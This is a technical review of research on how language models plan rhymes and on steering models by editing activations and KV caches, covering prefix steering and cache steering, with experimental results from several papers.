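Maar and colleagues also traced the cache route directly in Gemma2 9B. In one couplet, the first line ended in "brick" and the second began "And stood for years, enduring". Without steering, the model was more likely to continue with "every trick". After steering toward "-ain" at the line break, it was more likely to continue with "sun and rain". They then turned the steering off and replaced the outputs of just two attention heads, at the current token, with their values under steering. This recovered 89% of the shift between the two continuations,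 and 59 to 93% across four couplets. They had chosen the points to test because steering made a large difference there.

Both heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break throughout the second line, but they affect the next word only at certain points, usually near the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen describe a similar process in Qwen3, where features that signal the approaching end of a line direct attention back to the first line's rhyme. So an edit can have little visible effect for several words and then change one, because the model uses the stored rhyme only where it is relevant.

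### Writing the edit in English

The edits by Lindsey and colleagues depend on finding a feature for the desired word. A *natural language autoencoder* lets a researcher describe the change in words instead. It consists of two language models trained together. The verbalizer turns one activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor turns such text back into an activation. Training rewards a close match between the original and rebuilt activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that their autoencoders capture 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

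They repeated the carrot couplet with Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model. The text for the line break mentioned a rabbit several times. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two rebuilt activations, Δ, to the activation h at the line break, at one layer:

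h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The strength α is the length of the added vector relative to the activation. At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Neither word rhymes with "grab it", so the edit broke the rhyme as well as changing the word.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the edit's success rate at roughly 50%. Even at strengths that eliminated "rabbit", fewer than 80% of lines ended in "mouse" or "house", and some made little sense, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

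They also tried replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5 but had no effect on Opus 4.6. They suggest that the plan in Opus may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction is too imprecise. The first two explanations are consistent with the fact that an edit doesn't change the line break's entries in lower layers or any of the first line's entries. Later tokens may still get the plan for "rabbit" from those entries. Vitenko averages differences of this kind into a fixed direction for steering reasoning models.

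### Which open models use the line break

Ma and Rui tested three families of open models with pairs of prompts that differ in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations of one token, at all layers, from one prompt into the other and counted how often the new line rhymed with the other prompt's word:

| Model | Last word replaced | Line break replaced |
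|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3-1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B responded to the edit at the line break, although simple classifiers could predict the upcoming rhyme word from the activation there in the largest models of all three families. Replacing that information in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B had almost no effect because those models still used the last word of the first line to determine the rhyme.

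In Gemma-3-27B, the best token to edit depends on the layer. Replacing the last word's activation at a single layer works in early layers and largely stops working around layer 30. Replacing the line break's activation starts to work at about the same depth, and its success rate peaks at 63% in layer 33. Ma and Rui traced this change to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Editing the last word above those layers is too late because the heads have already copied the old rhyme. When Ma and Rui replaced only these five heads' outputs with those from a run with the other last word, 57% of lines switched rhyme. These figures come from five pairs of prompts, and the rate at layer 33 varied from 40 to 90% between pairs.

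Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Maar and colleagues could also steer Gemma2 9B at the line break, whereas the larger Llama-3-70B did not respond there. Estimates of the size at which planning begins differ mainly because researchers count different things as planning. Maar and colleagues put the threshold at 1 billion parameters, but in most of their models the edit that worked was at the last word of the first line. That edit may only change which word the model rhymes with, and the model could still choose the rhyme when it reaches the end of the second line. A successful edit at the line break is better evidence that the model has carried the rhyme forward before it starts the new line.

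In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for that evidence in four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and did not find it. In Gemma 2 2B, an edit that promoted "around" at the line break made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples. The rhyme six words later hardly changed. Lines ended in a word that rhymes with "around" (excluding "around" itself) 23 times with the edit and 17 times without it, a difference that chance easily explains. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which opens with the new word but keeps the poem's original rhyme.

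Jacopin had chosen features that directly promote particular words, which might miss a more abstract plan. A second experiment on the same model therefore replaced the line break's whole activation, at every layer, with the one from a poem that differed only in the word that set the rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment could have detected a true rate of about 1.4%. Jacopin's software recomputed the text for every new token, repeating the edit at the line break each time. In principle this is the same as editing once and keeping the cache, but Jacopin recommends checking it.

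Models anticipate upcoming words more readily over shorter distances. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3 models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the article depends on the next word, "accountant". The 0.6B and 1.7B models always produced "a". Only the 14B model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Features for the upcoming noun were already active in the smaller models, and multiplying them by five made the 4B and 8B models produce "an" much more often. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the question mark changed the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 of their models, before the answer word appeared.

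Hanna and Ameisen also tested less constrained text by asking models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. A classifier given the last prompt token's activations could often predict which animal Llama-3-8B would choose. But when they replaced that token's activations at every layer with those from a prompt that led to another animal, the other animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model tested, and the original animal usually stayed. Being able to predict a later word from an activation is therefore a poor guide to whether editing that activation will change the word.

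### Storing for later or reusing the present

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations for why an activation can contain information about later words. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes information at one token because it will help with later words, even though it doesn't help with the next one. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the next word, and the same information happens to be useful at later tokens.

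To compare pre-caching and breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues trained models "myopically", so that training did not adjust the computation at one token to improve predictions at later ones. If pre-caching mattered, these models should do clearly worse. Small models like GPT-2 did only slightly worse, which favours breadcrumbs. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for Gemma 2. It fits linear maps that predict words up to five tokens ahead from a single activation, and finds that these maps rely more on features that help predict the next word than on pre-cached features.

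Both results are averages over ordinary text, where a model seldom has to prepare a particular word far in advance. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that how far ahead a model prepares depends on the task. In models trained on an artificial grammar, the computation before the first output token carries information mainly about the next few tokens, while in path-finding it also carries information about much later steps. Similarly, Ma and Rui's classifiers predicted the word eight tokens ahead in general text no better than word frequencies alone, but did far better at about that distance in couplets.

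The five heads in Gemma-3-27B are the strongest evidence for pre-caching among the open models, since they copy a rhyme to the line break, where it has little effect on the first word of the new line. Ma and Rui caution that the copy might affect the output only when an experimenter replaces it. When Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens in the same model from attending to the line break, the model still rhymed well. It also rhymed well when they blocked only the last word of the first line, and it failed only when they blocked both. The model can therefore get the rhyme from either token, so an edit to one competes with the unedited copy in the other.

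## Steering only the last prompt token

Developers who steer a model usually want something broader than a rhyme, which depends on one word. They might want a polite tone or a refusal, and they typically add the steering vector at every token. One of the first steering methods edited only the start of the prompt, and researchers have recently returned to edits of that kind.

### From a few prompt tokens to every token

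Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built a steering vector from two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They ran both through the model up to a chosen layer, subtracted the second prompt's activations from the first's, and multiplied the difference by a coefficient. They then added the result to the activations of the user's prompt at the same layer, a method they called *activation addition*.

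The difference contains one vector for each token of the steering prompts, so it covers only the first few tokens of the user's prompt. "Love" and "Hate" are one token each, so that edit changes the activations of only one token. With this edit, the model continued "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Turner and colleagues showed the best of three completions for demonstrations like this one.

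Their more systematic test used a wedding vector. At the best layer, the vector led GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) to use wedding-related words in over 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without it. It also improved the model's predictions on existing sentences about weddings and had little effect on other sentences. Because the text in this second test was fixed, any effect beyond the edited tokens had to come through the cache.

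Other researchers soon began steering every token. Turner and colleagues contrast their method with inference-time intervention, developed independently at about the same time, which adds the same vector at all positions. A vector averaged over many examples represents one property rather than a sequence of words, so it has no natural position in the prompt. By 2026, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, by Bao, Li and colleagues, described vectors that act on both the prompt and the answer as the traditional kind.

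### One token against every token

Zhu and Zhu's method, *Prefix Steering*, uses an ordinary steering vector but stops early. If the last prompt token is position 0 and the generated tokens are positions 1, 2 and so on, the strength at position t is

cₜ = c₀ for t < k

cₜ = 0 for t ≥ k

The method edits only the last prompt token when k = 1, and also the first four generated tokens when k = 5. Zhu and Zhu compared both versions with every-token steering, a written instruction, and the unsteered model. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion.

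Three of their five tasks concern content or tone: responding safely to harmful requests, writing positively in reply to negative text, and writing politely in reply to impolite text. The other two require the solution to a mathematics problem to end with the line "The answer is" followed by the answer, in a LaTeX box for one task and in plain text for the other. Another language model judged whether each response met the target. Zhu and Zhu measured the damage to general ability using multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro for the first three tasks and the accuracy of the solutions for the last two.

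For the format tasks, the edit adds the difference between the last prompt token's average activation over 50 problems with the format instruction and its average over the same problems without it. This is roughly what the written instruction would have added at that token. For the other tasks, the difference is between 100 positive and 100 negative examples.

The added vector could be 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 times as long as a typical activation. At 10 times, little of the activation's original direction remains. Zhu and Zhu also tested COAST, which turns the activation to a set angle from the steering direction without changing its length. For each method, they chose the settings that gave the most control on 50 tuning examples while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's capability score.

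The short edits often kept much of the control of every-token steering and preserved more general ability. Steering one token usually reduced general ability the least, and steering five gave stronger control. In OLMo 3 7B, extending the edit further improved safety modestly and reduced capability more. In some settings, the strongest control still came from steering every token, or from schedules that weaken the vector gradually or adjust it at each token, but none of these was consistently better on both control and general ability.

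Written instructions worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box their answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to overcome that tendency.

Part of the advantage in capability may come from how Zhu and Zhu chose the settings. Their rule favours control until capability falls to 80%, so it will tend to pick settings that give up capability for control when a method allows it. The additive strengths they tested are also far apart. If the best strength for every-token steering were 0.3, the search could only have picked 0.1 or 1. But short edits also did well with COAST, where the search covered five evenly spaced angles. And when they plotted safety against capability across strengths in OLMo 3 7B, short edits had the better trade-off.

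### How an edit can replace an added prompt token

A written instruction also enters the context only once, and later tokens attend to it through the cache. Zhu and Zhu asked when editing an existing token could have the same effect as adding a new one. In their first theorem, they answer this for one attention head in one layer.

Call the last prompt token n and the added token p. Let aₙ and aₚ be the weights that a later token's query gives them, before all the weights are scaled to add up to one. Token n alone can replace the pair if the edit gives it the pair's combined weight and their average value:

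a′ = aₙ + aₚ

v′ = (aₙvₙ + aₚvₚ) / (aₙ + aₚ)

Suppose token n has weight 2 and value 3, token p has weight 1 and value 9, and the other tokens have a total weight of 97 and values of 0. With p in the prompt, the output is (2×3 + 1×9)/100 = 0.15. Without p, an edit that gives n a weight of 3 and a value of 5 produces the same output, 3×5/100 = 0.15.

Adding a vector r to the activation of n changes its key and its value together, so r has to get both right. Zhu and Zhu build it from two parts:

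r = [aₚ / (aₙ + aₚ)] · (hₚ − hₙ) + c·z

The first part moves the activation of n some of the way toward that of p, which gives the right value. The second part uses a direction z that the head's value matrix maps to zero, so it changes the key but not the value. Adjusting the number c gives the right weight. In the example, the total change in the attention score has to be log(3/2), or about 0.41. The theorem requires only that some such z affects the score for this query. This is easy to satisfy in a single head, because a typical value matrix reduces thousands of numbers to about a hundred and so maps many directions to zero.

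The vector r is built for one query, but each later token has its own query. The edited output still matches the prompted output if the query changes only in directions perpendicular to both kₚ − kₙ and the change that r makes to the key. If a later query instead doubles the weight of p and leaves the other weights unchanged, the prompted output rises to (2×3 + 2×9)/101, or about 0.24, while the edited token still gives 0.15.

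Zhu and Zhu prove that this error grows at most in proportion to the query's distance from the set of queries that preserve the match. Adding more prompt tokens, or editing more positions with the same vector, can add conditions and shrink that set. They also measured the errors on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, keeping the normalisation and position encoding that the theorem leaves out. The errors grew with distance and tended to grow with the number of tokens.

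### Why a match in one head doesn't guarantee the same behaviour

The theorem assumes that the later token's query and every other token's keys and values stay the same. In a running model, an edit in one layer changes them in the layers above. Zhu and Zhu therefore say that the theorem does not establish a match through the whole model.

Even within one layer, all the heads read the same edited activation, so a single r would have to work for all of them. Suppose a layer has activations of 4,096 numbers and 32 heads, each with values of 128 numbers. The condition on v′ alone gives 32 × 128 = 4,096 equations for the 4,096 entries of r. Each head's attention weight adds another equation, so there are 32 more equations than unknowns. Zhu and Zhu note that an exact solution for several heads may not exist.

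They steer with the averaged directions described above rather than with r, because r depends on the particular prompt and query. When they fitted a vector to reproduce the effect of a safety instruction on attention at the first generated token, it pointed partly in the same direction as the averaged one. The theorem gives a reason to try a short edit, but the evidence that short edits work comes from the behavioural tests.

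### Trading positions for strength

A stronger edit at one token can partly replace weaker edits at many. Suppose every-token steering adds λr at a set of positions S, and a single-position edit adds βr at position j. If r changes only the values, each edited token changes the head's output in proportion to its attention weight. The two methods then have the same effect when

β = λ · (Σ aᵢ over S) / aⱼ

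For example, suppose a later token gives the last prompt token a weight of 0.04 and the next four tokens weights of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, for a total of 0.10. Steering all five at strength 0.1 has the same effect as steering only the last prompt token at 0.1 × 0.10/0.04 = 0.25. If r also changes the keys, the match is only approximate.

Zhu and Zhu tested the rule in OLMo 3 7B by comparing single-token steering with steering at 128 positions with a strength of 0.1. Of the single-token strengths they tried, the one the rule predicts came closest to matching the attention output from steering all 128 positions.

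The formula also implies that no fixed strength can match every-token steering for long. If all edited tokens had equal weight, an edit at one token would need a strength of 1 to match ten tokens steered at 0.1, and a strength of 10 to match a hundred. A single edit of strength 1 would therefore be stronger than every-token steering before the tenth token and weaker after it. This comparison leaves out the direct effect of every-token steering on the token the model is currently processing. Zhu and Zhu did not use the rule to choose their strengths, partly because an edit that matched every-token steering might also reproduce its damage.

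### A refusal and a final answer

In one of Zhu and Zhu's examples, a user asks how to adapt a published method to make a synthetic opioid. After an edit to the last prompt token alone, the model writes "Sorry" and then refuses. The edit can produce that first word without the cache, because the model predicts it from the edited token's activation. Once "Sorry" is in the text, even an unedited model would probably continue with a refusal, so the rest of a long refusal may result from that one changed word.

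The format tasks are harder to explain this way. The required line comes at the end of a solution that can run to 4,096 tokens, and the judge ignores any earlier use of the phrase. The first word of a solution is a weak predictor of how its last line will look. The cache route is more plausible here, since later tokens could attend to the stored trace of the format direction when the model gives its answer. But the model might also mention the format early on, or adopt a layout that usually ends with a boxed answer, and the effect would then persist through the generated text.

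Zhu and Zhu name both possibilities and say their experiments do not distinguish between them. For refusals, a simple check would be to start an unedited model's answer with "Sorry" and count how often it refuses. For the format tasks, an experimenter could stop the edited run just before the last line, keep its reasoning, rebuild the cache without the edit, and let the model finish.

### How much one word can do

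Sinii and colleagues ran a test like the first of these for mathematical reasoning. One of the vectors they trained for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was for the last layer, where it can affect later tokens only by changing the generated text. They added it at every token, but its largest effect was on the first generated token, where it made "To" more likely.

Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and simply appended "To" to each prompt. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's own gain:

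| | Unsteered accuracy | With last-layer vector | Vector's gain | Gain from "To" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 14.3% | 29.4% | 15.1 points | 10–11 points |
| Most likely token | 24.8% | 38.7% | 13.9 points | 10–11 points |

A single word can thus have a large effect on a long solution even when the cache contains no edits. But that effect doesn't explain everything steering can do. With sampling, the best vectors in the middle layers raised accuracy to about 40%, a gain of roughly 26 percentage points.

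The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the favoured first word was "Step". The last-layer vector raised accuracy from 11.7% to 14.7% with sampling, but made almost no difference when the model always took its most likely token. There, appending "Step" worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest this is because the vector also disturbs later tokens, where it isn't needed.

These results show that a lasting change, such as higher accuracy, is poor evidence for the cache route when the edit is at the last prompt token, though they don't show that Prefix Steering works through the first word. To tell the two routes apart, an experiment needs to compare the edited run with an unedited run that starts with the same word.

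### Vectors trained for the prompt

Bao and colleagues also edit only a few prompt tokens, but they train the vector for those positions. For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they train on 72 instructions with answers that bring in the concept. Training adjusts the vector's direction and strength to make those answers more likely. They add the vector only while the model processes the prompt, so they describe this as mainly an indirect edit of the KV cache.

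They compared positions on AxBench, a benchmark for steering toward concepts. One score measures how well the answer includes the concept. The overall score combines this with fluency and with how well the answer follows the user's instruction. Both run from 0 to 2. In Qwen2.5-32B, the best scores at each position were:

| Tokens edited | Concept score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Every token, prompt and answer | 1.27 | 0.93 |
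| Whole prompt | 1.58 | 0.88 |
| First two prompt tokens | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Last two prompt tokens | 1.28 | 1.11 |
| First and last prompt tokens | 1.24 | 1.10 |
| First two and last two | 1.33 | 1.16 |

Editing the whole prompt brought in the concept most strongly but gave the lowest overall score. Editing four tokens gave the best balance, both here and in two smaller Gemma 2 models. However, the prompts averaged only 13 tokens for Qwen, so four tokens made up almost a third of a typical prompt. Bao and colleagues did not report results for editing a single token.

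The first two tokens come before the rest of the prompt, so an edit to them can influence the answer's first word only through attention from later tokens. The concept score of 1.00 for this edit therefore suggests that the cache can start the effect without a direct edit to the activations that predict the first word. Once the model has mentioned the concept, its own text can reinforce it.

The effect was weaker with longer prompts in the smaller models. Bao and colleagues steered the models as they solved arithmetic problems with prompts of about 1,000 tokens. With the standard training objective, the four-token vectors scored 0.36 and 0.49 overall in the Gemma models, compared with 0.66 and 0.64 for every-token steering. In Qwen2.5-32B, the four-token vectors scored higher, at 1.04 compared with 0.75 for every-token steering, which severely damaged the quality of the answers. The drop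 in the Gemma models is consistent with dilution in a longer context, but the change of task may also have contributed.

### Whether ordinary vectors can move to the prompt

Bao and colleagues say that vectors made for use at every token, including difference-of-means vectors, "cannot" simply be converted into prompt-only ones. Their reasons are that the two kinds work through different mechanisms and have different best directions, and that someone would still have to search for the right strength. Zhu and Zhu nevertheless got useful control by adding difference-of-means vectors at one prompt token.

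The second objection is about effort, and Zhu and Zhu did search for a strength and a layer for each combination of model and task. The first objection applies less clearly to their vectors, because they computed them from activations at the last prompt token and added them at the same token. A vector trained to work at every token has no such connection to that token.

The two papers also test different behaviors. Once a model has written the first word of a refusal, the rest can follow, and the models can already refuse, be polite or box an answer. AxBench requires an answer that includes an unrelated concept and still does what the user asked. Even when applied at every token, difference-of-means vectors scored only 0.297 and 0.322 overall on this task in the two Gemma models. Prompt-only vectors trained with a preference objective, which contrasts answers with and without the concept,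 reached 0.803 and 0.905. The difference-of-means vectors, which are untrained, therefore had little effect to lose when applied only to the prompt.

Turner and colleagues show with their wedding vector that an untrained edit to a few prompt tokens can introduce a topic, but they counted any completion with a wedding-related word as a success, even if it made no sense as a reply. Bao and colleagues leave how to choose directions and strengths for untrained vectors to future work. Until someone tests Zhu and Zhu's vectors on AxBench, the results support only the claim that one token is enough for some behaviours and that harder ones may need a vector trained for the position. This claim is narrower than either paper's title might suggest.

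### When the next word isn't the one that matters

The last prompt token is a good place to edit if the answer's first word largely settles the outcome. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, studied a case where it doesn't. They gave Llama-3.1-8B examples of sentences followed by exact copies, then asked it to copy "It is snowing." They steered toward the past tense at different positions:

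| Position of the edit | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt's sentence | It was snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt's sentence | It is snowing. |
| Last prompt token | It is snowing. |
| Generated token just before the verb | It was snowing. |
| First generated verb token | It is snowing. |
| Final tokens during generation | It was a day… |

An edit at the last prompt token directly affects the choice of "It", which has no tense. To change the verb, it would have to influence the next step through the cache and compete with the unedited "is" in the sentence the model is copying. An edit at the generated "It" directly affects the choice between "is" and "was". An edit one token later is too late because "is" is already in the text. Editing all the verb tokens in the prompt works without editing any answer tokens, because it changes the cached entries that the model copies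 from.

Prompt edits worked when the model had to repeat a sentence but failed when it had to put the sentence into a different tense. Edits during generation were more effective in both tasks. The case study was small, with two target tenses and three sentences per task. Klerings and colleagues also took their steering method from experiments that edited every generation step. By Zhu and Zhu's rule, a single edit may need to be much stronger than repeated edits, so some of the failures at the last prompt token could be partly because the edit was too weak, as well as because of its position.

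## Editing the stored keys and values once, before generation

Zhu and Zhu's edit to the last prompt token changes both the prediction of the answer's first word and the keys and values that later tokens read. Belitsky and colleagues' method, *cache steering*, changes only the stored keys and values, so any effect on the answer must start with the cache, even if the generated text then prolongs it.

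### How cache steering works

Belitsky and colleagues wanted small models to reason step by step before answering. They built pairs of prompts that begin with several solved examples and end with the same question. The examples in the positive prompt include reasoning that GPT-4o wrote, while those in the negative prompt give only the answers.

They ran both prompts through the model and recorded the keys and values at the last token, usually the line break that opens the model's reply. Averaging the differences over N pairs gives one vector for keys and one for values at each layer l:

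Sₗᵏ = (1/N) Σ (kₗ⁺ − kₗ⁻)

Sₗᵛ = (1/N) Σ (vₗ⁺ − vₗ⁻)

To steer the answer to a new question, they let the model read the prompt and fill the cache as usual. They then edit the entries of one token, once, at every layer:

kₗ → kₗ + cᵏSₗᵏ

vₗ → vₗ + cᵛSₗᵛ

The coefficients cᵏ and cᵛ set the strength of the edit. By the time the last token's entries are in the cache, the model has already computed its prediction for the next token, so editing them then would not change the first generated word. Belitsky and colleagues therefore append a neutral token, such as a line break or a space, after the token they edit. The model processes this extra token after the edit, so its prediction of the first word uses the altered entries.

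They chose the coefficients separately for each model and benchmark. The coefficient for the keys was almost always zero, so most of their benchmark results come from editing only the values.

### Accuracy on four benchmarks

Belitsky and colleagues tested six models with 0.36 to 8 billion parameters. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, GSM8K of arithmetic word problems, CommonsenseQA of everyday knowledge and PIQA of practical physical reasoning. They compared cache steering with a reasoning prompt ("Let's think step by step") and with activation steering at every generated token. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.2-3B when it always takes its most likely token:

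| | No edit | Reasoning prompt | Activation steering | Cache steering | Cache steering and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 74.32% | 77.13% | 74.23% | 79.27% | 79.52% |
| GSM8K | 68.54% | 71.57% | 68.38% | 67.17% | 72.10% |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.27% | 72.56% | 69.12% | 72.32% | 72.48% |
| PIQA | 69.42% | 76.93% | 72.31% | 73.34% | 76.88% |

Across all six models, cache steering beat the unedited model in 20 of 24 comparisons. The average gain was 2.6 points on ARC-Challenge, 1.6 on PIQA, 1.0 on CommonsenseQA and 0.1 on GSM8K.

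The advantage was less consistent when the models sampled their answers. Cache steering had the higher five-run average in only 14 of 24 comparisons. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 74.6% to 77.7% on ARC-Challenge, a gain well beyond the standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.8 points. Its drop on GSM8K, from 68.2% to 67.6%, was only about half the steered runs' standard deviation of 1.2 points. Qwen2-0.5B fell from 45.7% to 42.4% on CommonsenseQA, with standard deviations of just over one point, although Belitsky and colleagues describe the sampled results as improvement or parity.

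The reasoning prompt did about as well as cache steering, which beat it in 13 of 24 comparisons, including all six on ARC-Challenge but only two of six on GSM8K. In Llama-3.1-70B, cache steering had a clearer advantage on a subset of the MATH benchmark, where it raised accuracy from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the reasoning prompt lowered it to 62.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, both methods raised accuracy from 40.4% to 45.0%.

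Cache steering also beat activation steering in 19 of 24 comparisons. However, Belitsky and colleagues applied the activation vector at one middle layer but edited the cache at every layer, and they tried only three strengths when searching for the best activation steering. They also didn't test the activation vector as a single edit at the last prompt token. Their comparison therefore can't show that editing once is better than editing repeatedly.

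### Longer answers that start differently

The edit changed the form of the answers much more than their accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, the average answer from SmolLM2-360M grew from 22 to 315 tokens, but its accuracy rose only from 24.3% to 27.1%, close to chance for four choices. The average answer from Llama-3.2-3B grew from 190 to 301 tokens on ARC-Challenge but only from 171 to 179 on GSM8K. Belitsky and colleagues suggest that the models already write out their reasoning on GSM8K because they saw that dataset in training, which would also explain why steering toward reasoning gained so little there.

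Longer reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct answer. When asked how the invention of the windshield wiper helped people, Llama-3.2-1B correctly chose safer driving in bad weather without the edit. After the edit, it reasoned that wipers reduced the time drivers spent stopping and starting, and picked the option about keeping people from driving too fast.

In all three examples that Belitsky and colleagues print for this model, the unedited answer opens with "The correct answer is" and the edited one opens with "To". Appending "To" to the prompt was enough to raise accuracy in Sinii and colleagues' experiments. Cache steering may work similarly, with the edited cache changing the first word and the changed text then causing much of the later difference between the answers. Starting the unedited model's answers with "To" would test this.

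Belitsky and colleagues built one vector for each of five reasoning styles and tried each on 20 questions with SmolLM2-360M. The answers matched the intended style 95% of the time for numbered steps and if-then chains, 90% for analogies, 35% for a strategy followed by its execution, and 15% for deductions with bracketed labels. The three most successful styles have recognisable openings, such as "Step 1:" or "Just like", which could lead even an unedited model to continue in the same style.

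### Whether a one-time edit can compound

Belitsky and colleagues argue that cache steering avoids a weakness of activation steering. When a researcher adds a vector to an activation, every higher layer processes the result, so additions at several layers accumulate, and repeating them at each new token adds still more. But no layer reprocesses a past token's stored keys and values, so Belitsky and colleagues conclude that cache steering can edit all layers "without risk of compounding".

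The edited token's value at layer 20 differs from the original by exactly cᵛS₂₀ᵛ, whatever the edit did at lower layers. The edit also cannot build up through repeated additions, because it is made only once.

The argument doesn't cover the tokens that read the edited entries. At the first layer, some of the edit passes into the extra token's activation. This change carries into the second layer, where the token reads another edited entry, and so on through the remaining layers. If each of 30 layers adds 0.01 in the same direction, the total change is 0.30. If each layer also amplifies the incoming change by 5%, the total is 0.66.

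The change can also build up along the text, because each new token stores altered entries that later tokens read. Suppose each new token takes in a change of 0.02 directly from the edited token, plus half the average change in the tokens between them. The change then rises toward 0.04 and levels off. If each new token instead took in the full average or more, the change would keep growing without any further edit.

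Belitsky and colleagues did not track the change from token to token, but they tested how sensitive accuracy is to the settings. In Llama-3.2-1B on ARC-Challenge, accuracy peaked at 55.0% with a value coefficient of 6 and fell below 52% when the coefficient exceeded 8. This gradual decline is some evidence against runaway growth in the change. Accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 55.7% as the number of prompt pairs varied, and from 52.4% to 55.8% as the number of examples per prompt varied. The model scored 53.7% without the edit, so the choice of settings matters about as much as the edit itself.

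Belitsky and colleagues report one failure that looks like oversteering. With the strategy vector, every answer began with "Strategy:", and half of them then repeated the word in a loop. They suspect the edit was too strong, since they had not tuned it for each style. The edited entries remain in the cache, so they could keep making the word more likely after the model has written it. Each repetition in the text also makes another more likely. To separate these causes, an experimenter could stop after the first "Strategy:", restore the unedited cache and let the model continue.

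Editing many layers of the cache can also do harm. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, multiplied the cached keys of a prompt's instructions by 100 in Llama-3.1-8B. Keeping this scaling on throughout generation helped slightly at one or two layers, but accuracy dropped steeply as they added more. They got better results by checking each token and using fewer layers whenever the edited model favoured a word that the unedited model gave a low probability. This shows that editing every layer of a cache isn't safe in itself, but not that cache steering has the same problem, because their edit is far more drastic and covers many tokens.

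However, a mismatch in the cache doesn't have to grow. Li ran a 28-turn test in which a field kept changing and the model worked from an outdated cache with corrections appended. Its next-token scores stayed close to those from full recomputation, with cosine similarity above 0.99 and no drift. In a separate test with reused caches, differences of less than 1% in these scores were enough to change the written reasoning, which agreed with that from full recomputation only 31 to 78% of the time.

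### Why position makes keys harder to edit

Most current models use *rotary position encoding*, which marks a token's position by rotating its key. It treats the key as a series of number pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the position. For a token at position i with activation h, the cache holds

kᵢ = R(i)·W_K·h

vᵢ = W_V·h

where R(i) is the rotation and W_K and W_V are the learned matrices for keys and values. The rotation doesn't apply to values.

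In the standard version, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token. If a token at position 0 stores this pair as (1, 0), a token with the same content at position 3 stores it as about (−0.99, 0.14), almost the opposite direction. Adding a key from one position to a key from another can therefore cancel the content that the edit should strengthen.

Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, added differences between cached examples to another cache. Editing both keys and values at a strength of 1 left only 27% of the outputs coherent, while editing the values alone left all of them coherent.

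Cache steering may have the same problem. The positive prompts are longer than the negative ones because they contain reasoning, so their last tokens sit at later positions. If the software stores keys after rotation, as is usual, subtracting them mixes differences in position and content. This could be why Belitsky and colleagues so often ended up with a key coefficient of zero.

The rotation is known, though, so software can undo it. *PatchKV* (2026) gives the correction for moving a key to a new position:

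k_new = R(new)·R(old)⁻¹·k_old

Rotating a cached key to match its new position corrects the position but doesn't update the key's content for a changed context. When Li moved cached text to a new position, the model's decisions matched those from full recomputation 78% of the time with the rotation and 18% without it. Steering vectors for keys might work better if researchers undid each key's positional rotation before averaging and reapplied it at the target position.

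Kang and Kim avoid the problem by multiplying keys by a number instead of adding to them. This changes a rotated key's length but not its angle, so its position information stays intact. They found scaling keys more effective than scaling values, so keys can be useful targets for edits.

### How value-only steering compares with text

Pustovit built 30 pairs of code examples with the same structure and variable names. One version of each handles errors and checks its inputs, and the other doesn't. The edit adds the difference between their cached values to another cache, at strength s:

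V → V + s·(V_good − V_bad)

It happens once, before generation, but it applies to a whole stretch of cached text rather than to one token. Pustovit then gave the models 15 coding tasks and counted defensive patterns in each answer, on a scale from 0 to 9:

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| Best value edit | 1.93 | 2.47 |
| Examples as text in the prompt | 3.67 | 3.80 |

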